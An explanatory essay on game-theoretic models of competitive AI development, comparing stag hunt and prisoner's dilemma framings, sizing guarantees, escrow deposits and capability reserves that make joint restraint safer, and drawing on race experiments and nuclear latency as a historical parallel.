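# Hedges, reserves and guarantees that reduce the cost of restraining AI development alone

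## Why restraining alone is costly, and the ways to soften the cost

In AI development, hedges, reserves and guarantees are arrangements that reduce what a company or state loses if it slows down and its rivals do not. Restraint means deliberately slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI. Many people who build these systems want the option of a slower pace, but slowing down alone is harder. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes every company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace that September, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), but the pressure remained. Fear of falling behind can keep everyone racing, including those who would gladly stop if the others did.

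### Two developers and four payoffs

Suppose two AI developers of equal strength must each choose whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. Game theorists label each developer's possible results with four letters. R, the reward, is what a developer gets when both hold back. T, the temptation, is what it gets by racing while the other holds back. P, the punishment, is what each gets when both race. S, the "sucker's payoff", is what a developer gets by holding back while the other races. The numbers below are invented to compare different remedies on one scale.

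| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer restrains** | R = 10 | S = −4 |
| **The developer races** | T = 7 | P = 4 |

This is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story by Rousseau, which Robert Jervis applied to disarmament in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a poorer meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one may leave because he suspects that another will leave first. The other hunter might misunderstand the plan, chase a rabbit on impulse, or distrust a third hunter. Voicing this suspicion makes things worse, because it gives the others a reason to distrust the hunter who spoke.

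A game of this kind is a stag hunt when R exceeds T and P exceeds S. It has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and joint racing, in the sense that neither player gains by changing course alone. If T were 12 instead of 7, racing would give a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would still prefer joint restraint to joint racing, but joint racing would be the only stable outcome of a single round.

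Even in the stag hunt, where joint restraint has the highest payoff, racing can be the safer choice. A developer that restrains gets 10 if its rival also restrains and −4 (S) if the rival races. A developer that races gets 7 or 4 in the same two cases. If the rival is equally likely to do either, racing has the higher expected payoff, and game theorists call joint racing the risk-dominant outcome. Restraint becomes worth choosing only when the probability that the rival will also restrain is above a minimum, called the confidence threshold. The worse S is, the higher that threshold.

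### Which game is the AI race?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best-known case that the AI race is a stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma". It accepts two premises held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. It argues that, given these premises, the race is a disaster even for the side in front. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the leader's data centres first. Losing control of a system able to defeat any army would be catastrophic, and a race leaves less time to learn how to control it. If the leader does keep control, a handful of its own people end up with power that no constitution can check. On this view, the payoff from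 racing while the other side holds back (T) is lower than the payoff from joint restraint (R), so a state would cheat only out of fear that the other was cheating.

They conclude that verification can be far from perfect, because the confidence threshold falls as the gap between joint restraint and joint racing widens. But the threshold also depends on how much worse it is to restrain alone than to race together, and in their own account of what states want, being at an adversary's mercy is a worst case.

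*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects risk, and exactly one of them reaches AGI. The winner gets A and the other country gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), but also brings the loss c. If the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds the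 gain, it is a stag hunt, which is a type of coordination game.

In their payoff table, once the rival is accelerating, both countries face the catastrophe term c whatever the cautious one does, so c does not affect its choice. By holding back, the cautious country loses (0.5 − x)(A − B), the same as if there were no danger. Fear of catastrophe can raise the payoff for mutual restraint (R) above the payoff for accelerating alone (T), but it does not narrow the gap between the payoff when both accelerate (P) and the payoff for restraining alone (S).

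A forum essay from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses similar reasoning to arrive at a stag hunt. In its model, the type of game depends on the chance that the winner loses control of its AI and on how bad that would be compared with how good winning would be. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a chance above 10 percent is enough to make the game a stag hunt. This condition doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to the rival, which the essay offers as an answer to people who dread losing. The answer is weaker than it looks, because dread of losing can easily make both sides race even though it cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

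The opposing view is that the winner takes everything. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI might stay behind for good, which would make any arms-control agreement very unstable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) model this view as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for restraining alone. They then lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers of a race. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, since a rival might steal the leading model, sabotage the project, or follow so closely that no single advance is decisive. They conclude that racing no longer dominates. Strictly speaking, though, racing in their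 revised matrix still never does worse than restraint, and it does better when the rival races. That advantage is now the only reason to race in the model, and it depends on the payoff of 0 for restraining alone, which they leave unchanged.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the strongest version of the pessimistic argument. Tan models a race already under way, in which each side decides when to deploy. A catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so it cancels out when each side compares leading with following, and the prospect of a larger catastrophe doesn't restrain either of them. A larger catastrophe even widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational players deploy even though the expected value, including the risk, is negative.

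This conflicts less with the RAND result than it first appears to, because the same cancellation occurs in the RAND table once the rival accelerates. Tan assumes by default that the rival accelerates, while Abraham and colleagues treat this as a choice that is still open. They disagree about whether joint restraint is still possible and whether the follower gets roughly nothing, as Tan assumes. Tan proposes legal liability for whoever deploys unsafely and a rule that the winner shares the prize. Sharing the prize is similar to the instruments considered here because it makes second place less bad.

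The states may not be in the same position, which complicates any simple verdict. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which has a lead, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It finds four possible "worlds", depending on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about the technology. In the first, both states pause. In the second, both race, which happens most readily when they are almost level. The third is the stag hunt, in which each state does best by matching what the other does. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. A lead therefore already gives the leader some protection if it pauses alone, which the laggard lacks.

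The other complication is that the game may be repeated. Jervis noted that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can behave much like a stag hunt, because a player who cheats now loses cooperation later. But AGI might arrive only once, and in Abraham and colleagues' model its arrival ends the game. In their repeated version, cooperation survives more easily when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when the cautious pace brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat of retaliation is therefore weakest when AGI is close, which is when it would matter most.

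These models can't establish which game the world is in, since nobody has measured the winner's prize or the shared risk. The payoffs in the table above assume a stag hunt. This matters because the type of game determines which instruments can work. In a stag hunt, raising S is enough to help because it lowers the confidence threshold, and a developer that is confident enough in its rival's restraint has no wish to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, raising S doesn't reduce the temptation to race while the other side restrains. If S rises above P, the game becomes Chicken, in which each side would give way to a determined racer but would prefer to be the racer. Joint restraint then requires something that also brings T below R.

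### Jervis on the costs of being exploited

The idea of raising S, the payoff from cooperating alone, goes back to Jervis. He listed five things that make cooperation more likely in both games: larger gains from cooperating together, smaller losses from cooperating alone, smaller gains from exploiting the other side, higher costs of mutual conflict, and more confidence that the other side will cooperate. He thought fear of exploitation was the main driver of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

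The mechanism Jervis described works mostly by giving a state time. A state that can survive a betrayal does not have to guess what its rival will do, because it can wait and respond, choosing after its rival instead of at the same time. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about the size of S, the payoff to a state that restrains itself when its rival does not. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

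Financial guarantees can have a similar effect. Jervis discussed a proposed "safety net" for white Rhodesians, which would have guaranteed them fair payment for their property if they left the country. He assumed that all of them were willing to stay if most of the others stayed, but late leavers would get less for their property, so the prospect of a mass exodus gave everyone a reason to leave early. Guaranteeing payment to people who left could therefore persuade them to stay. Jervis was analyzing a proposal, so there is no outcome to check his reasoning against, but the same reasoning applies directly to a developer that fears being the last to abandon restraint.

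A state can also improve its rival's S. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, since a less vulnerable rival has less reason to panic. But Jervis warned that a state nobody can hurt may use its safety to exploit others. He preferred a situation in which a state could survive betrayal but a general breakdown of cooperation would still badly hurt everyone.

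How much of this carries over to AI depends on whether an exploited developer would have time to react. If Aschenbrenner is right about a few months' delay, there may be little margin to protect. Katzke and Futerman raise a related objection. They write that when a state's survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs, so they rely on verification instead. This objection is strongest against promises of money and weaker against a capacity to resume development that the state itself controls.

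Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the idea to AI companies. Their five factors closely follow Jervis's list: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. Low exposure means a smaller expected loss from cooperating when the other side does not. A company can reduce its exposure by making that loss smaller or less likely. Customers who pay more for safe products already reduce it a little, because a careful firm then earns something for its care. The paper considers a company that spends enough on testing and delays a risky release. A company that stopped development altogether would presumably have more to lose. The paper also observes that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but many solutions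 to a stag hunt fail in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Who pays for the protection

The instruments differ in who bears their cost, and this largely determines what each requires and which payoffs it changes.

| Who bears the cost | Instruments | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| The restrainer | Reserves, exit rights | Raise S |
| A third party | Guarantees, refund bonuses | Raise S, or reward a failed offer to restrain |
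| The defector | Escrow | Raises S and lowers T |

A restrainer can protect itself. It can keep a reserve of chips, staff, models and facilities that lets it resume quickly, or insist on the right to leave an agreement once a rival starts racing, which limits how long it can suffer the loss. A reserve is attractive because it needs nobody's permission. But a rival may be unable to tell a reserve from preparations for breakout, a sudden attempt to acquire the forbidden capability, which would again raise Jervis's worry about invulnerable states.

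A third party, such as an ally, might instead promise to protect or compensate a restrainer that is exploited. Such a promise costs little unless someone cheats. An assurance contract works earlier. It binds its signers only once a set number have signed, so nobody has to go first. A sponsor can add a refund bonus, which is paid to the signers if too few sign. These arrangements require someone with the means and a reason to pay. Compensation alone also does not change T, although an ally could lower T by promising to act against the racer.

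In an escrow arrangement, each side deposits money or assets with a neutral holder, who pays them to the exploited side if the depositor breaks its word. The payment both reduces the victim's loss and penalises the defector, so a large enough deposit could work even in a prisoner's dilemma. Escrow also requires the most agreement beforehand, because the parties must settle on the holder, the sum and what counts as a breach. A developer that expects to gain everything by winning may still defect and accept the loss of its deposit.

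## How much protection makes joint restraint the safer choice

### The confidence threshold

A developer deciding whether to slow down can go wrong in two ways. It can race when its rival would have restrained, which costs it R − T, or 10 − 7 = 3. Or it can restrain while its rival races, which costs it P − S, or 4 − (−4) = 8. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint has the higher expected payoff when p × (R − T) is greater than (1 − p) × (P − S). Solving for p gives the confidence threshold:

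p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

With these payoffs, p* is 8/11, or about 73 percent. A developer that thinks its rival is 70 percent likely to hold back would still do better to race.

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten generalized this comparison in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. For each stable outcome, they multiplied the amounts the two players would each lose by departing from it alone. The outcome with the larger product is risk dominant. When both players face the same payoffs, joint restraint is risk dominant if R − T exceeds P − S, which happens exactly when p* is below one half. Here R − T is 3 and P − S is 8, so joint racing is risk dominant. Protection has to close the gap of 5.

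### How large each instrument must be

Suppose an ally or a fund pays an amount g to any developer that restrains while its rival races. The payment raises S to −4 + g, so a developer that restrains alone loses 8 − g compared with joining the race. Joint restraint becomes risk dominant when that loss falls below 3, which means g must exceed 5. If g exceeds 8, restraining alone is better than a joint race, and restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does. A guarantee that large might never cost the guarantor anything, because neither developer would have a reason to race.

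The first units of a guarantee lower the threshold least. A payment of 2 lowers it only from 73 to 67 percent. A payment of 5 lowers it to 50 percent, and just 3 more units bring it to zero. Trust from other sources reduces the payment needed. If inspections have convinced a developer that its rival is 60 percent likely to show restraint, a payment of just over 3.5 is enough.

A deposit can be smaller because each unit counts twice, lowering T and raising S. Suppose each developer deposits an amount d and forfeits it to the other if it races alone. The loss from racing by mistake rises to 3 + d, the loss from restraining by mistake falls to 8 − d, and joint restraint is risk dominant once d exceeds 2.5. If both race, the two forfeits cancel out. This assumes that the holder of the deposits catches every breach, and the deposit has to be larger if some go unnoticed.

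A reserve is harder to size because it has a running cost. Say that a reserve of chips and staff raises its owner's S by h, because the owner can resume sooner, and lowers the rival's T by k, because a lone racer's lead doesn't last as long. How quickly the owner can restart determines both numbers. Keeping the reserve costs c, and a restraining developer pays this whether or not its rival restrains, so c comes off both R and S. If both developers keep such reserves, joint restraint is risk dominant when (10 − c) − (7 − k) exceeds 4 − (−4 + h − c), or more simply:

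h + k > 5 + 2c

A reserve with h = 4, k = 2 and c = 1 falls just short, since 6 is less than 7. Raising h to 5 and k to 3 at the same cost is enough and lowers the threshold to 44 percent. But if the reserve's cost c is greater than 3 + k, racing against a restrained rival has a higher payoff than joint restraint, so joint restraint is no longer stable.

These sizes are in the same invented units as the payoffs, where each developer gains 6 when both move from racing to restraint. An outside payment therefore has to be worth nearly as much to the victim as the whole benefit of joint restraint, while a deposit can be worth less than half of it. Someone could plausibly make a large enough outside payment to an exploited company that mostly loses revenue. It is much less clear that any sum of money would be worth 5 units to an exploited state that loses its security.

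### When racing alone pays best

In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 12, a developer that is certain its rival will restrain gets 10 by restraining and 12 by racing. An outside payment to a developer that restrains while its rival races changes neither number, so no such payment can make joint restraint stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a game of this type between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

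A deposit of d reduces a lone racer's payoff to 12 − d, so joint restraint is stable once d exceeds 2. But with a deposit of 3, a developer would still need to be 83 percent sure that its rival will choose restraint to choose it too. Joint restraint becomes the safer, or risk-dominant, choice only when d exceeds 5.

Joint restraint is unstable unless the reserve takes enough away from the racer, which here requires k to exceed 2 + c. This is true however well the reserve protects its owner.

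| Instrument | T = 7: risk dominant if | T = 12: stable if | T = 12: risk dominant if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside payment g | g > 5 | Never | Never |
| Deposit d | d > 2.5 | d > 2 | d > 5 |
| Reserve (h, k, cost c) | h + k > 5 + 2c | k > 2 + c | k > 2 + c and h + k > 10 + 2c |

Nobody knows the value of T for advanced AI, which is a reason to prefer instruments that lower T. A deposit of 6 makes joint restraint risk dominant in both games, while an outside payment of 6 does so only in the stag hunt.

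### Why the safer outcome might prevail

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason for using the 50 percent benchmark in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). The benchmark would otherwise look arbitrary, because a developer usually knows something about its rival and has no obvious reason to treat the rival's choice as a coin toss. In a global game, each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs.

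Suppose racing brings an extra payoff θ, whatever the rival does, and each developer can only estimate θ. If θ is above 3, racing is always better, because even against a rival that restrains, it yields 7 + θ, which exceeds the 10 from restraint. If θ is below −8, restraint is always better, because even against a rival that races, it yields −4, which exceeds the 4 + θ from racing. Between those values, joint restraint and joint racing are both stable.

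If a developer's estimate of θ is just under 3, its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is a roughly even chance that the rival's estimate is high enough to make it race for certain. At even odds, racing has an expected advantage of θ + 2.5, which is positive, so this developer races too. A developer with a slightly lower estimate can work this out and faces the same even odds, so it also races. The same reasoning applies at each lower estimate down to θ = −2.5, where the advantage disappears. Starting from the other end, it spreads restraint upwards from −8 to −2.5, which is also where the risk-dominant outcome changes. At θ = 0, which gives the original payoffs, both developers therefore race, even if their estimates are almost perfect and both would prefer joint restraint.

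The coin toss therefore comes from each side's private uncertainty about what the other side believes. If both developers learn the payoffs from the same public source, the argument no longer holds, and both outcomes are possible again. Shared information about the dangers of AI, or about what a lone racer would gain, could then help even without changing any payoff.

Evolutionary game theory gives the same rule. In a 1993 paper on learning and long-run equilibria, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied populations in which players learn from results and occasionally try something at random. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues applied this approach to AI, comparing the chance that a single restrainer takes over a population of racers with the chance that a single racer takes over a population of restrainers. In a large population, the first is more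 likely when R + S exceeds T + P, which is the risk-dominance condition rearranged.

There are good reasons to doubt that either argument describes the AI race. A handful of leading developers may get one chance at this decision, which leaves little time for a population to learn by imitation. They can also talk to each other, and they have years of evidence about each other's behaviour. Harsanyi and Selten's theory gave priority to an outcome that is better for everyone, and used risk dominance, which favours the safer outcome, only when no outcome had that advantage. Under that rule, two rational developers in the stag hunt would both restrain. Risk dominance is best treated as a measure of how much mistrust an agreement can withstand.

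### The threshold in models of the AI race

The payoff table in Abraham and colleagues' RAND model of two countries racing to AGI implies a particularly simple confidence threshold. In the stag hunt, it is the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), divided by the shared loss from catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues compare the gain and the loss only to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt.

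Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a country that holds back while the other accelerates wins 30 percent of the time. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the loss from catastrophe is 20, joint restraint is stable, but each country needs to be 80 percent sure that the other will hold back. Joint restraint is risk dominant only if the loss exceeds 32, twice the gain. So a danger can be serious enough that the countries no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, yet racing can still be the safer choice.

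Sharing the prize also lowers the threshold. If the winner must give the loser 10, the gain from accelerating alone falls to 12, and the threshold falls from 80 to 60 percent. Like a deposit, the transfer affects both sides at once.

Han and colleagues modelled a race over many rounds, in which safe developers advance at speed 1 and unsafe ones at a higher speed s. An unsafe developer risks a setback, with probability r, that wipes out its winnings. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any revenue along the way. Measuring payoffs per round as shares of the prize, two safe developers get 1/2 each, a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets practically nothing, the unsafe one gets (1 − r)s, and two unsafe developers get (1 − r)s/2 each. Putting these into the risk-dominance condition gives:

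r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, safety is risk dominant only when the setback risk is above 78 percent. But two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones whenever the risk is above 33 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone, because developers there drift towards unsafe work even though everyone would gain from safety. Adding developers that start out safe and then copy their rival doesn't move the boundary in a short race, so the threat of retaliation has little effect.

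The dilemma zone contains two games. Between 33 and 67 percent, an unsafe developer gains by exploiting a safe one, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 67 and 78 percent, it is a stag hunt in which racing is the safer choice. Compensating the exploited side could therefore be enough to secure joint restraint only in this upper range, which is about a quarter of the zone. In the rest, something also has to reduce the racer's gains.

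#### More than two developers

With N developers, Han and colleagues add up a restrainer's payoffs over every possible number of restrainers in the group, from 1 to N. They compare this with a racer's payoffs added up over every number of restrainers from 0 to N − 1. Restraint is risk dominant when

Π_restrain(1) + … + Π_restrain(N) ≥ Π_race(0) + … + Π_race(N − 1)

where the number in brackets counts the restrainers. This amounts to treating every possible number of restraining rivals as equally likely, which with two players is the familiar coin toss. In the short race with s = 1.5, moving from two developers to five raises the necessary setback risk from 78 to 94 percent. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and that developer wins.

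The cost of protection also rises with the number of developers. Suppose that a single racer reduces every restrainer's payoff to −4, and that a racer gets 7 if all the others restrain and 4 otherwise. The payment to each victim must then exceed 5 with two developers, 6.5 with three and 7.25 with five. There are also more victims to pay. If one of five developers races, the guarantor owes the other four more than 29 in total, compared with just over 5 for the single victim when there are two developers. Guarantees that seem affordable with two superpowers could therefore be far too expensive for a whole industry.

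These results assume that all developers are alike. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race on networks, where each developer competes only with those it is connected to. The risk-dominance boundaries predicted behaviour well when every developer had the same number of competitors, but much less well when a few developers had many competitors and most had few. In these uneven networks, unsafe development was rarer under almost all conditions, in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use this effect by focusing on a well-connected minority. If they are right, the calculations above may overstate the protection that an uneven industry needs, and a guarantor might do best to protect the most influential developers.

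### Two experiments on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this model into an online game, which 340 people completed. They played in pairs, with each player representing a company. In every round they chose Safe, which moved their company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid 2.4 units immediately against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while Safe paid 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

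Playing Unsafe created a delayed risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers did not face this risk and kept their small earnings from each round.

Fernández Domingos and Han give expected totals for players who always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe. From these totals, we can calculate a confidence threshold for each group and compare it with what people did from the second round on.

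| Maximum setback risk | R | T | P | S | Confidence threshold | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | None: racing always pays more | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 68% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3% | 56.4% |

The threshold falls from 68 percent in the 60 percent group to 3 percent in the 90 percent group. Racing is therefore risk dominant in the 60 percent group, and restraint is risk dominant by a wide margin in the 90 percent group, yet people in the two groups behaved almost identically. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that the higher risk would produce more safe play, and the data did not support it. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played either. The only detectable difference was with the 10 percent group, which the researchers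 added after seeing early results.

This counts against risk dominance as a forecast of behaviour but doesn't refute it. The table covers only people who never change their approach, whereas many participants reacted to their rival. The setback rule is also hard to work out during the game, and the stakes were low. But Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model includes players who copy their rivals, and it also implies much less unsafe play at 90 percent risk than at 60 if players reliably adopt the strategy with the highest payoff. The model fits the data only after the researchers allow for a lot of random behaviour.

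The rival's last move was a much better predictor. The odds that a participant would play Unsafe more than doubled when the rival had just done so. Fear of exploitation could explain this, but so could retaliation or simple imitation.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, each additional step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of playing Unsafe, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out how the participant opened the game. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, the relationship reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. All these analyses were exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that they don't isolate cause and effect, because each choice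 depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. The experiment makes it reasonable to hypothesize that falling behind drives unsafe development, but doesn't establish it.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the two-player game with seven language models in place of people. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. It was 56 percent for people, but their individual strategies varied far more than those of any one model. Some models were much more sensitive to the stated risk than people were. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never did when it was 90 percent.

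The models reacted differently to falling behind. The gap between the players was the best predictor of GPT-5-nano's choices, while Claude Sonnet 5, like people, responded mainly to its rival's last move. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when leading and 33 percent when last, while GPT-5.4-nano did so in 84 to 87 percent regardless of its position. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors in either GPT model, contrary to what Han and colleagues' theory would suggest, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

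Instructions affected the models' play more than position did. Telling a model that it represented a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised its unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. It is unclear how well the models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Language models' choices here are a poor substitute for those of human participants and weak evidence of how the leaders of a company or a state would react to falling behind.

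Neither experiment varied what a safe player receives after losing to an unsafe one, which is the payoff that matters most for protection. In the human game with a 60 percent maximum risk, an outside payment of about 11.5 units (23 pence), or a deposit of half that size, would make restraint risk dominant for players who stick to one choice. Testing this would be cheap, but the result is hard to predict. Participants ignored a huge change in the threshold when the setback risk caused it, but a payment to the loser would directly address the fear of being left behind.

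## Nuclear latency: staying able to build the bomb without building it

Most of what we know about keeping a reserve during restraint comes from nuclear weapons. Nuclear latency is a country's capacity to build a bomb that it does not have. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024), a talk on a book of the same name, counts 33 countries that have developed the most sensitive bomb-making technology since the 1940s. Only ten countries ever built a bomb, and nine have nuclear weapons today. The countries that developed the technology but never built a bomb are the closest historical parallel to an AI developer that stops work but keeps its chips and staff. Japan and Germany have had this capacity for decades without being attacked, but Israel and the United States bombed Iran in 2025 and again in 2026.

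### From uranium to a weapon

A usable bomb requires fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), a device to set it off, and a missile or aircraft to carry it. The material is by far the hardest part, according to "The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence," the first chapter of Fuhrmann's 2024 book.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is U-238. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of U-235. Power reactors typically use uranium with 3 to 5 percent U-235, while weapons designers usually want over 90 percent, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

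Reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than its enrichment percentage suggests. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of U-238 for each atom of U-235. At 4 percent enrichment there are 24, and at 60 percent there is less than one. A plant that makes reactor fuel has already removed most of the unwanted atoms, and the same kind of machine can remove the rest. The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and can be separated out in a reprocessing plant. Because both kinds of plant have civilian uses, a country can come close to a bomb without deciding to.

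Getting an enrichment or reprocessing plant takes years. Countries have needed about six years on average to show that their technology worked, and ten to produce significant amounts of material. Only seven of the 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuges succeeded. Those seven took 15 years on average to build a large plant, and Iran took 21. But a country that already has such a plant may need only months to make a bomb. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could make a crude device within a year, and other analysts' estimates range from under six months to two years.

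Estimates also differ because people measure different things. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put Iran's breakout time, the time it needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at one or two weeks. Breakout time usually leaves out the work of turning the material into a weapon. In June 2025 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said while defending an attack on Iran that a weapon might be a few months or a year away. Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran by a former White House counter-proliferation official, cites both estimates.

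### Latency and hedging

Hedging is a deliberate policy of staying close to a bomb, whereas latency is a capability that a country may have for any reason. Ariel Levite's influential 2002 article *Never Say Never Again* defines hedging as keeping, or appearing to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons within several weeks to a few years, using the country's own technology. Levite was studying countries that had turned back from building weapons, so hedging can accompany a retreat from the bomb as well as an advance towards it. A country may find it easier to give up a weapons programme if it keeps the means to restart.

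Hedging and a civilian nuclear programme can look alike from the outside. Fuhrmann counts Germany and Japan as hedgers, although both had civilian reasons to build their plants. Other governments judge largely by what a country is doing at the time. In the early 1980s Argentina and Belgium could have built a bomb in about the same time, and Belgium might well have finished first. But Argentina was working on enrichment, while Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974. Argentina's programme worried other governments, but Fuhrmann finds no sign that Belgium's capacity did.

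### How latency protects a country that abstains

The simplest protection latency offers is insurance. If a rival arms or a new threat appears, a latent country can build the bomb quickly instead of starting from nothing. Fuhrmann estimates that this head start could be more than two decades. In the payoffs used earlier, latency raises S.

A latent country may also deter its rivals before anything happens. Fuhrmann distinguishes three ways of doing this:

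- **Deterrence by proliferation** is a threat to build the bomb if a rival does something unwelcome. In 1961 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said that Egypt would obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them.
- **Deterrence by delayed attack** is a threat to build a bomb after an attack and then use it. In 1977 a Yugoslav general warned that if anyone attacked his country, it would arm with nuclear weapons and a third world war would follow.
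- **Deterrence by doubt** relies on a rival's fear that the country may already have a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might have one.

But this can easily fail. Israel built the bomb despite Nasser's threat, and Egypt never built one. The American-led coalition invaded despite Schwarzkopf's worry.

If a country mainly fears that its rival will race, only deterrence by proliferation helps much. Hardly anyone would believe a threat to launch a nuclear attack on a rival merely for arming, but a threat to arm in return is much easier to believe, and it lowers T.

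Latency can also give a country bargaining power over its allies. In 1973 Spain, which was not yet in NATO, showed the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, a study concluding that it could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, interprets this as a demand for more protection. The tactic works only if the ally objects to the country having a bomb, and Donald Trump has in the past endorsed the idea of Japan having one. The tactic can also damage the alliance. When South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, the American ambassador wanted to warn the South Korean government that the whole security relationship was at risk.

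### Fuhrmann's three conditions

One weakness of latent deterrence is that the punishment comes late. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in little more than a month, and probably no non-nuclear country today could build a bomb in time to stop a conquest that fast. Even if an attacker expects to be punished eventually, the leader who ordered the attack may have left office by then. Building a bomb is also expensive, brings sanctions and strains alliances, so rivals may doubt that the defender would do it. Worst of all, they may attack first to prevent the defender from building one.

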